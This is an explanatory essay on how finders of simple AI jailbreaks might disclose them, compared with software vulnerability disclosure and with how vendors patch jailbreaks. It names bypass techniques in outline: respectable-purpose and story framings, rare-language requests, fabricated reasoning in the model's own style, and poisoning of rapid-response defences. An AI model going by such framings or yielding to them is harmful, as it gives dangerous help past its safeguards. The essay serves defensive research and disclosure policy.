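# Disclosure norms for easily reproduced AI jailbreaks

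## What is a trivially reproducible jailbreak, and what can its finder do with it?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware or help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. Some jailbreaks take custom software and weeks of specialist work. Others only require rewording the request, such as by adding an innocent reason or setting it in a story. The finder of such a jailbreak may be a user, a hobbyist, a journalist, an academic or a professional tester, and has to decide whom to tell. There are few established norms to guide that decision. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel (March 2025), described researchers who were unsure what to report, when, and to whom.

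One finder, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), explained such a decision in *ADVERSA*. The study used one language model to try to persuade Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to do harmful tasks, such as writing a phishing email and faking an academic abstract. Each target faced five tasks, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per task. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. In all four, the attacking model had presented the request as academic research or ordinary professional work.

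Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, published a paper in March 2026 without first telling Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, reasoning that the framings were "widely known" and revealed no new technical flaw. The paper leaves out the exact prompts because Owiredu-Ashley thought they could help people with bad intentions.

Either decision looks reasonable alone, but the two conflict. Withholding the wording protects nobody if everybody already knows how to do this. If the wording does add something, the three companies lacked it too and could have used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, points out that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it. Even when a type of trick is widely known, somebody has to test a particular model to learn whether the trick currently works on it.

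Both halves can be defended, because a company can easily write its own examples of a familiar framing, while a novice might fumble the wording and so would gain more from the exact text. The results give this argument only weak support. Three successes in the first round suggest that the wording needed little polish, although the attacking model had trained on more than 10,000 adversarial examples and so isn't comparable to a novice. Owiredu-Ashley also lists that model among the released materials, so people with the hardware to run it could produce new prompts of the same kind. One conversation per pairing is too few to show how reliably any of the prompts work.

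### Why a change of wording can undo a refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse mostly by fine-tuning it on demonstrations and then on human ratings of answers. The resulting tendency to refuse is most reliable for requests close to the training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested older Llama models on harmless requests that they wrongly refused, and found that they refused less often as the rewording moved further from the training examples. The same training also rewards helpfulness, so a request with a respectable purpose creates a conflict between helping and refusing. The network's internal signals may be another cause. *HARC* (2026) found that in small open models the signal for "this is harmful" is partly separate from the signal for "refuse", and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the second whether or not the first is active. Better training has not solved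 the problem so far. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three small open models, and none produced refusals that were robust and easy to correct without reducing general ability.

Refusal training is one of several safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Others include filters on inputs and outputs and the monitoring of accounts, so a rewording that gets past the training may still be blocked by a filter. How well these safeguards work together varies widely between vendors, the companies that develop or serve the models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched four leading models for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a wide range of harmful requests. (A narrow jailbreak works for only a few.) It found many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Claude Fable 5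 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a search can miss jailbreaks, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Easy to use and easy to find

A jailbreak is trivially reproducible if an ordinary user, once told about it, can carry it out in a few tries, in plain language, without tools or expertise. This ease of execution differs from ease of discovery, which is how likely someone is to find the jailbreak without being told. People often confuse the two because the simplest tricks tend to be easy both to use and to find.

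Giving a respectable reason for a request is one such bypass. A user who is refused will naturally explain why they want the information, and many of those explanations are true. Some people must get past a safeguard this way without ever having heard of jailbreaks.

How easy a jailbreak is to discover depends on who is looking. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among known techniques, putting the request in a language that was rare in the model's training data, such as Swahili. Many current models now resist this. Repeating it takes only a free translation site, which is about the most equipment the definition allows. Few English speakers would think of it, since nothing about a refusal in English suggests that another language would work better, but a Swahili speaker might come across the weakness during an ordinary chat.

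Data on real conversations show that most jailbreaks in circulation are simple. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) collected 2.2 million conversations and compared jailbreak attempts with normal chat on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. The difference was negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons. The study identified jailbreaks by an automatic toxicity score, which will count some exchanges that are merely crude and miss polite requests for dangerous help, and the models are now old. Still, the result is consistent with users trying whatever comes to mind. Creo and colleagues also warn that researchers might devise more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople then replicate. Such jailbreaks would be easy to execute even though they were hard to discover.

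There is some evidence that discovery is the scarce part. On the two weaker models, *AI Security Leaderboard* found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks when experts guided the search as when it was random. An earlier study, *Do Anything Now* (2023), gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from public forums and websites and counted 803 accounts that helped create and share them. Only 28 of those accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, which suggests that a few persistent people can supply many copiers.

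Security professionals already score these properties separately. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a rating method with separate factors for ease of discovery, ease of exploit and awareness, meaning how well attackers already know the flaw. In July 2026, Anthropic drew a similar distinction in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks. It scores "ease of weaponization" on the assumption that the attacker has the recipe, and "discoverability" by how easily the attacker can get it.

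The draft scale, however, scores awareness as part of discoverability, so an obvious bypass reported in confidence qualifies for two contradictory scores. It gets the full discoverability score because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. OWASP's three-way split avoids this contradiction by treating awareness and ease of discovery separately. A finder's choice about disclosure changes how many people know of a bypass, but not how easy it is to discover. Publication can therefore add most to public knowledge when a bypass is easy to execute and hard to discover. Whether that knowledge gives anyone uplift, meaning help towards a harmful aim beyond what they could get elsewhere, depends on what the model then provides.

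### The finder's choices

A finder has six broad options, and they differ mainly in who ends up knowing.

| Choice | Who learns of the bypass | Who stays uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure: publishing all details at once, with or without notice to the vendor | Anyone who looks, including people who would misuse it | Nobody by design, though a vendor that is not watching may hear late |
| Technique-level publication: giving the kind of method and its success rates, without the exact prompts | The public, in outline | Vendors and outside checkers who need the exact prompts |
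| Private report with an embargo, a period in which the flaw stays out of public view | One vendor | Other vendors with the same weakness, users and governments, until the embargo ends |
| Report to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports to all affected vendors and sets publication dates | Every vendor the coordinator can identify, and later the public | Users and the public until the publication date |
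| Report to a government | The officials who receive it | Users, other governments, and the vendor unless officials pass it on |
| Silence | Nobody | Everyone who has not found it independently |

Full disclosure requires no contract or reply from a company, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers post their findings on X. The vendor then learns of the jailbreak at the same time as the people who would misuse it.

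Technique-level publication is meant to avoid this. A current example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks. Under its rules, the public does not see prompts or templates, developers learn the general failure mechanism but not the test prompts, and authorised auditors can see the rest under controlled conditions. Withholding the prompts from developers is partly meant to stop them from tuning a model to pass those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. This compromise suits complicated attacks better than simple ones. Naming the type of attack reveals little about a jailbreak that depends on a long string of odd characters, but it reveals most of a jailbreak that consists of a certain kind of excuse. *ADVERSA* has this problem because it withholds the prompts but prints the framings.

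In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. With jailbreaks, publication may never follow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the reward programmes OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons bind participants to confidentiality with no end date. A report to one company also leaves the others uninformed, and Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Not all professional testers give developers advance notice of every bypass. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers early notice of universal jailbreaks and a few other severe weaknesses, but classes most safeguard weaknesses separately as "behavioral flaws".

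A coordinator could reach the vendors that a single report misses. The best-known one in software is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. A coordinator may still miss some companies, because they do not always say when they build models into their products.

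A finder who reports a jailbreak to a government may set off consequences far larger than a fix, because the government can act on the report itself rather than just pass it on. In 2026, an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

Some finders tell nobody. Shayne Longpre, quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, says that some keep flaws secret because they fear being banned or prosecuted for breaking a company's terms of use. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or report people who test a system in good faith, would remove part of that fear. A finder who stays silent doesn't spread the bypass, but someone else can still discover it independently. That might have taken a while with the language trick, but it can happen with the respectable reason whenever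 a user meets a refusal and explains what the request is for.

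## How are software flaws disclosed, and what has that achieved?

In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked two of England's most respected locks. He took 25 minutes, in front of witnesses, to open a Chubb lock on a door that protected valuable papers. He then spent 51 hours over 16 days opening a Bramah padlock, which had sat in its maker's shop window for many years with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Some people worried that discussing such weaknesses openly would teach dishonesty. Hobbs and Dodd answered in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", while honest owners lacked this knowledge and needed it to protect themselves.

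The makers did improve their locks. Chubb added teeth and notches that blocked the published method. Bramah examined the padlock, found it inferior to its newer locks in three respects, and refitted it. It is less certain whether thieves already knew the method. According to Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people knew of it until Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England. Publicity may therefore help thieves even when a method is already in print. Hobbs's method at least needed special tools and a delicate touch, unlike an easily reproduced jailbreak.

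Software developers have had much the same argument since the late 1980s. CERT/CC began work in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet. Critics of private reporting complained that vendors left flaws unfixed as long as nobody outside knew about them. They favoured full disclosure and could publish flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a practical reason not to simply keep unfixed flaws secret: without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel they have to publish to force vendors to act.

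CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not a patch existed. Both sides criticised the rule. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that the delay helped "the bad guys", who didn't need 45 days, but added that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides.

These disputes led to coordinated disclosure, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. Researchers agreed to delay publication for a few months, during which they could still tell other affected parties, and vendors accepted that publication would follow. Governments have since written the practice into law. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists several examples, including a requirement that US civilian agencies have disclosure policies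 and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which obliges software manufacturers to run a disclosure process.

### One report, from discovery to advisory

A finder usually starts by sending the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the vendor doesn't answer or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the next steps. Analysts try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they are short of staff. If they accept it, they contact the vendor and plan to publish an advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, 45 days after the first contact attempt, unless the parties negotiate another date.

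The advisory credits the finder, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous. CERT/CC will also post a vendor's statement, even if the vendor disputes the finding. The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own identifier. People who run the software can then check whether they need to act.

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, contacts vendors directly and follows a different timetable. On 10 August 2026 it reported five flaws in VirtualBox, an Oracle program that runs one computer system inside another. Within about a week of a report, the team announces the vendor, product and deadline, but no technical details, a practice that Willis (2025) introduced. Oracle had until 8 November to fix the five flaws and fixed them all on 15 September, 36 days after the report. Under the *90+30 policy* then in force, Project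 Zero would publish the technical details 30 days after a timely fix, to give users time to install it. If Oracle had missed the deadline, Project Zero would normally have published them on day 90. It could give a vendor up to 14 more days to release a patch that was nearly ready, and would then have published on day 120.

Project Zero replaced those rules on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, regardless of when or whether the vendor fixes them, and that the period would shrink to 60 days in 2027 and 30 in 2028. The team made the change partly because AI helps attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one. AI also lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting an extra 30 days after a fix no longer did much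 to keep the flaw secret. The team kept a 90-day period for now because vendors warned that an abrupt cut would expose users to unfixed flaws.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter disclosure periods for flaws the company finds in other people's software. It gave a similar reason, that if one model can find a flaw, someone else using another model is increasingly likely to find it too. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows much longer periods but grants no extensions.

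| Organisation reporting the flaw | Days before publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Usually sooner, decided case by case |
| Project Zero | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 90; from 1 January 2027, 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for others | 7 |
| VulnCheck | 120 | 7 |

Most of these organisations allow exceptions for flaws that are unusually hard to fix, such as those that require a change to a technical standard.

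### Do vendors patch faster under pressure?

Vendors meet most of Project Zero's deadlines. By 2020 they were fixing 97.7% of its reports within 90 days, according to the team's figures, published in Security Magazine. More recent results look worse. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists 46 reports from 2026 that were at least 90 days old on 3 November. Vendors had resolved 37 of them (about 80%) on time and three late, and had left six open.

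Only 15 of the 46 flaws were fixed within 30 days. Unless vendors speed up, a 30-day deadline would mean publishing about two thirds of such flaws before they are fixed. These figures also don't measure the effect of the deadline itself, because there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang attempted such a comparison with flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. In a 2010 paper they concluded that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016) reanalysed their data. After adjusting for severity, vendor size and other factors, it concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch on average than publicly disclosed ones, or 63% longer in a revised model.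 In the model that gave 35%, the gap was about 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones. Without the adjustments, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch. The post suggests this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

There are good reasons to doubt the reanalysis. Its model explains little of the variation in patch times, a limitation noted in the post. The model also estimates how quickly patches arrive, so its positive coefficient for private reporting would normally mean *faster* patches. On that reading, the adjusted result agrees with the raw data and contradicts the post's conclusion. The original finding may still be right, but it comes from software sold more than twenty years ago and depends heavily on how the analyst handles severity.

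Publishing working attack code is a more aggressive form of pressure, and there is less evidence that it works. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had used. They reported in a press release (TMCnet, 2020) that releasing attack code before a patch existed did not create a sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. The sample leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, including any that a vendor fixed in time because of the publicity.

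### Do attacks rise after publication?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. A patch shows attackers what the vendor changed, and many users are slow to install it. But patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a secret one caused a temporary spike.

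The amount of detail disclosed also affects attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws disclosed publicly in full with flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Full disclosure made the first attack come sooner, sped up the spread of attacks and exposed a larger share of the target population. According to a Temple University summary, the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers concentrated their activity in a shorter period and moved on sooner.

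The attackers in both studies had to turn a description into working code, and that delay gave defenders some time. AI has now removed much of that delay. The Decoder reported a case in which AI turned a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced specialists days. Plain-language jailbreaks never involved much delay, because the description is usually enough to try one.

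### How often do two people find the same flaw?

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, so its value depends on how often flaws are rediscovered. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla argued that if rediscovery is very unlikely, a flaw left alone would probably have harmed nobody, and publishing it reveals it to attackers who would not have found it. Rescorla also saw no good evidence for the popular claim that embarrassment leads vendors to write safer software.

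Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and counted how often separate people reported the same one. This rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. In those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original flaw's disclosure. An earlier version put the rate at 15% to 20%, but Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in it. Even the corrected figure is above the 1% to 9% reported by previous studies. One of those, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, from the research organisation RAND, estimated that about 6% of flaws were rediscovered within a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*).

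The rates differ largely because the studies counted different things. RAND had access to about 200 attack tools that a private group had kept for its own use, and counted a rediscovery when somebody else made the underlying flaw public. The flaws in such a collection are probably harder to find than most. Herr and colleagues used the developers' own records for popular products, which many people search for flaws at the same time, often for a reward. Those records show duplicate reports even when neither finder published anything. The gap between Chrome and Android suggests that the choice of product and period also matters.

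RAND's data are also private, and Flashpoint complained that this made the low figure impossible to check. An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet leaves no record, so all of these studies miss such discoveries, including Andy Ozment's 2005 study, which used the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins. The published rates are therefore better read as minimums.

They are also out of date. Clemens Lang, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, but did not say how often (Lang, 2026). A week after another AI-discovered flaw in Linux became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Other people who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours, The Decoder reported.

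Even a vague hint may now be enough to find a software flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, who used AI agents to find an unpatched flaw after learning only roughly what it concerned. When Willis introduced Project Zero's early announcements in 2025, he expected them to give attackers no material help because they named only the vendor and product. That may still be true of such sparse notices, but Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that publishing the general method can help attackers even if the details are withheld.

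None of these studies measured jailbreaks. Finding a browser flaw has usually taken expertise or, more recently, a capable model and some computing time. Jailbreaking a model with a simple rewording takes none of these, so it's reasonable to expect people to rediscover such jailbreaks more often, except for less obvious tricks such as the Swahili one.

### When secrecy helps defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed judging any disclosure by how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Knowing a military convoy's route mainly helps attackers, so commanders keep it secret. Disclosing a weakness in widely shared software may mainly help defenders, because many people can fix it and attackers would find it anyway. Some information helps both sides a great deal, which favours sharing it with selected defenders.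 If information helps neither side much, there is little reason to restrict it.

Swire argues that hiding a defence works best against a first attack. It works less well when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, unless defenders keep changing the defence. A covered pit, for example, may catch the first intruder, but everyone who hears about it will walk around it. Computer systems usually favour the attacker because each attempt takes little effort and attackers can share what they learn quickly.

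A chatbot looks similar because a user can retry a refused request in seconds and post whatever works, although account bans make repeated attempts harder. Swire's model therefore implies that secrecy gives little protection against a bypass that anyone can find. Whether publication is worthwhile also depends on whether defenders can use the information, for instance by changing a filter, warning users or choosing another model. If they can't, publishing a simple bypass may help neither attackers nor defenders much.

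The model works less well for a bypass that is easy to use but that few people have found. How much publication would help attackers then depends on how long they would have taken to find the bypass themselves, which users of the model have to estimate.

### Flaws that are already public or obvious

Software practice has fairly clear rules for flaws that are already public. Under Silvanovich's new policy, Project Zero may publish its own details once others have done so. VulnCheck treats any published patch as public disclosure, even if the vendor has announced nothing. Several policies also shorten the disclosure timetable to a week when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The reasoning is that an embargo can't keep information from people who already have it, but does keep it from users.

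There is much less agreement about obvious flaws that nobody has published. CERT/CC's policy allows earlier or later disclosure of threats "of an especially serious (or trivial) nature", but "trivial" there seems to describe how little harm a threat could do, and the policy doesn't say whether disclosure should then come earlier or later. Silvanovich points out that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. A finder who holds back a bypass because its output is dangerous is therefore relying on the bypass being hard to find, and should check whether it is.

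Open-source developers have gone furthest towards treating obvious flaws as public. In April 2026, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find whatever a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Another contributor, Jacob Bachmeyer, agreed that developers should consider these flaws "already publicly known". In a later thread, Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a participant pointed out that projects have to work to keep embargoes. Meanwhile, someone else can repeat the search and either send the project a duplicate report or exploit the flaw while the project is still keeping it secret.

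Fox (2026), however, writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on human judgement and trust. Silvanovich also still sees some short-term benefit in delaying disclosure, even though attackers are more likely than before to find a flaw during the embargo. Even if someone could find a flaw tomorrow, not every attacker necessarily has it today, so a vendor that can ship a fix within days may gain something from even a short embargo.

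## Can a jailbreak be fixed the way a software flaw can?

A short embargo is worth keeping only if the vendor can fix the problem before the embargo ends. For most software flaws, a programmer changes the faulty code, and the attack normally stops working on every computer that installs the update. A jailbreak uses wording that weakens a model's learned tendency to refuse, and there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct. The vendor can make that wording succeed less often, but can seldom show that it has fixed the problem.

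A jailbreak can reasonably be called fixed if the original prompt almost never works, close variants seldom work, and the model doesn't refuse many more honest requests than before. The last condition has no real equivalent in software, but it is needed here because a vendor could stop every jailbreak by making the model refuse everything.

### What a vendor can do after a report

The vendor first has to reproduce the jailbreak, which may take many attempts because the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. It can then use one or more of four measures.

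| Measure | What it stops | How soon it can work | Who is wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the string | Copies of the reported prompt | Almost at once | Anyone whose honest request contains the same words |
| Add or update a classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless | Prompts or answers that resemble its training examples | Days to weeks | A share of all users, which depends on how strict the vendor makes it |
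| Retrain the model on examples | Possibly the whole type of trick | Often months | People whose requests resemble the new examples |
| Ban accounts | One person's attempts, until that person opens another account | As soon as the vendor notices the misuse | Few people, but each loses all access |

Blocking a jailbreak's exact wording is least effective against the simplest jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) points out that a request has one meaning, or a few, but can be worded in endlessly many ways. A block works best on a prompt that contains a long run of odd characters, since no honest user would type it. If a jailbreak only gives an innocent reason for the request, blocking its wording would also block students and nurses who give the same reason truthfully.

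A classifier sits outside the model, so the vendor can update it without changing the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic turned a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, into two classifiers that guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. One checked the user's input and the other checked the answer. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the second classifier reassesses the answer with each new word or word fragment and can stop it partway through. This should help against simple rewordings, which change the request much more than they change the dangerous answer. In tests, the classifiers strongly resisted jailbreaks, caused few extra refusals and moderately increased running costs.

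Retraining changes the model itself but takes longer. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), it takes so much time and money that the refusal training of models in use is often months or more behind the newest jailbreaks. Retraining can also make the model worse at other things, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they compared training methods on small models.

Bans work best against people who need many attempts, because those attempts leave evidence. Someone who gets an answer on the second try with a polite excuse leaves very little evidence, and a false excuse looks much like a true one.

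### A few examples or years of work?

Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit the kind of reporting that works for software. It excluded them from the reward programme for AI flaws it launched in October 2025, saying that such a programme is not "the right format" for problems with a model's content (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) asked users to report these problems through the feedback buttons in Google's products instead. The buttons record details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". Google has also said that fixing these issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

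Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote and reject that last statement. They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples, and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested almost exactly that claim on three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each with a classifier that screened requests. They attacked these systems with six kinds of jailbreak, such as hiding the request inside a writing task, leading the model on over several turns, or putting the request in code. The defenders then saw one successful example of each kind. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the defenders used these to update their protection in five ways.

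Retraining the classifier on the imitations worked best, cutting the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average. The researchers also tested altered versions of each attack, for instance with one code swapped for another, and the retrained classifier cut the success rate of those by 93.6%. Automatically written text patterns, a more flexible form of string blocking, reduced the success rate of the original kinds of attack more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect against the altered versions than the classifier did.

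When defenders retrained the classifier using only the examples, the average success rate across original and altered attacks was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. A vendor that adds only the reported prompt to its training data would therefore get a much weaker fix than the one reflected in these headline figures.

The experiment also favoured the defence in two ways. First, the altered attacks were prepared in advance, so nobody studied the updated classifier and tried to beat it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design around it. Second, the test of wrong refusals used harmless requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, from which two filters had already removed inappropriate messages. Such filters might remove a request like a nurse's question about fatal doses, which a stricter classifier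 might refuse. The updated classifier had also trained on requests from the same collection, which the researchers say may partly explain why wrong refusals rose so little. Nobody yet knows how many honest but sensitive requests this kind of fix would block.

Piet and colleagues studied how long such protection lasts. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, in date order. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it weekly on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3%, compared with 4% without retraining. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

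Weekly retraining worked because the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 changed slowly. The researchers point out that retraining would not keep up with a completely new kind of jailbreak. They left out jailbreaks written for a single harmful request and assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier. The study therefore doesn't cover a user who rewords one question until it works, which is a common way to find a simple bypass.

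Fixing jailbreaks quickly also creates a risk. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes how someone can corrupt a system like *Rapid Response* by submitting specially altered jailbreaks, which the system imitates and learns from. A vendor that accepts reports from anyone probably needs a person or another program to check them before the system uses them, which adds some delay.

The evidence favours Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the question that matters for an embargo. A vendor with a classifier in place can probably block most of a reported family of prompts within days or weeks. Google is right that this doesn't fix the weakness in the model itself, but that is a poor reason to turn away detailed reports, because long-term training also needs examples. The difficulty of the science also doesn't fully explain the vulnerability of Google's own models, since the search in *AI Security Leaderboard* found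 many universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in the models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A vendor may not act quickly even when it could. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tests models for many of the leading developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies alone decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. A finder who agrees to an embargo may know that a fix is possible in a week without knowing whether anyone has started on it.

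### Do known jailbreaks work on later models?

Old jailbreaks mostly fail on new models, as they should if fixes last. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly within a family. However, some small models resisted complicated jailbreaks only because they couldn't follow the instructions and produced irrelevant answers, not because they had better safeguards. That inability won't protect them against a jailbreak in plain language, which is much easier to follow.

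*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) provides a more direct test. It measured a new attack on leading models in May 2026, then retested it on GPT-5.6 Sol after the researchers had disclosed the attack and vendors had updated their models. The attack was much weaker but still worked some of the time. Two other attacks, which rely on very long prompts full of harmful examples, failed because OpenAI's filters rejected them before they reached the model. The retest can't show how much the disclosure contributed, because it used a newer model that may resist attacks better for unrelated reasons.

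Newer models are not always safer, either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran the same two families of attack against three Claude models and used a panel of five automated judges to decide which attempts succeeded. The success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5, but 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. These attacks can adjust to the model, so the figures measure general resistance, not whether a particular old prompt still works. They still give a finder reason to retest a bypass after each release, even if an earlier release blocked it.

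*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers one explanation for why patches don't last. Prompt injection is an attack in which text from a less trusted source, such as a web page, takes on the authority of a more trusted one, such as the user. Developers mark each piece of text with a hidden label for its source, which should determine how much authority the model gives it. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source mostly by how the text sounds.

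To demonstrate this, they inserted fabricated reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, into users' messages. Six OpenAI models that had almost never yielded to standard jailbreaks complied with about 60% of harmful requests on average. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal signals, which source the model was attributing a passage to. By this measure, the model treated text in the style of its reasoning as its own reasoning, even when it was labeled as a user's message.

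Ye and colleagues argue that current defences work by memorising known attacks without fixing the underlying confusion, which makes injection a "perpetual whack-a-mole problem". In a blog version of the paper quoted by Willison, they say this will continue unless models learn to tell sources apart properly. So they don't consider the problem unfixable in principle, but they don't think patching individual attacks will solve it.

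The paper's argument applies only to jailbreaks in which a chat message imitates a more trusted source, such as the developer's instructions. Ordinary users also find jailbreaks that rely on a false reason for the request. The model can correctly identify such a message as the user's and still act on the reason. Memorised defences would probably also be weak against these jailbreaks, since a new excuse may not resemble the old ones, but the paper doesn't test this.

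A patch can be worth delaying publication for even if new variants of the jailbreak will keep appearing. Most people who use a published jailbreak copy it, so a patch that blocks the copied version protects against them until somebody adapts it. To provide that protection, the patch has to arrive before publication and hold for a while, but it doesn't have to be permanent.

### How the comparison with software breaks down

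AI companies' products also have conventional software flaws, and one of these shows how jailbreaks differ. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how someone watching a user's encrypted internet traffic could guess the topic of a chatbot conversation. The observer can't read the words, but chatbots send their answers in small pieces, and the size and timing of the pieces vary with the topic. In tests on 28 models, the attack distinguished questions about money laundering from other questions with high accuracy for most models.

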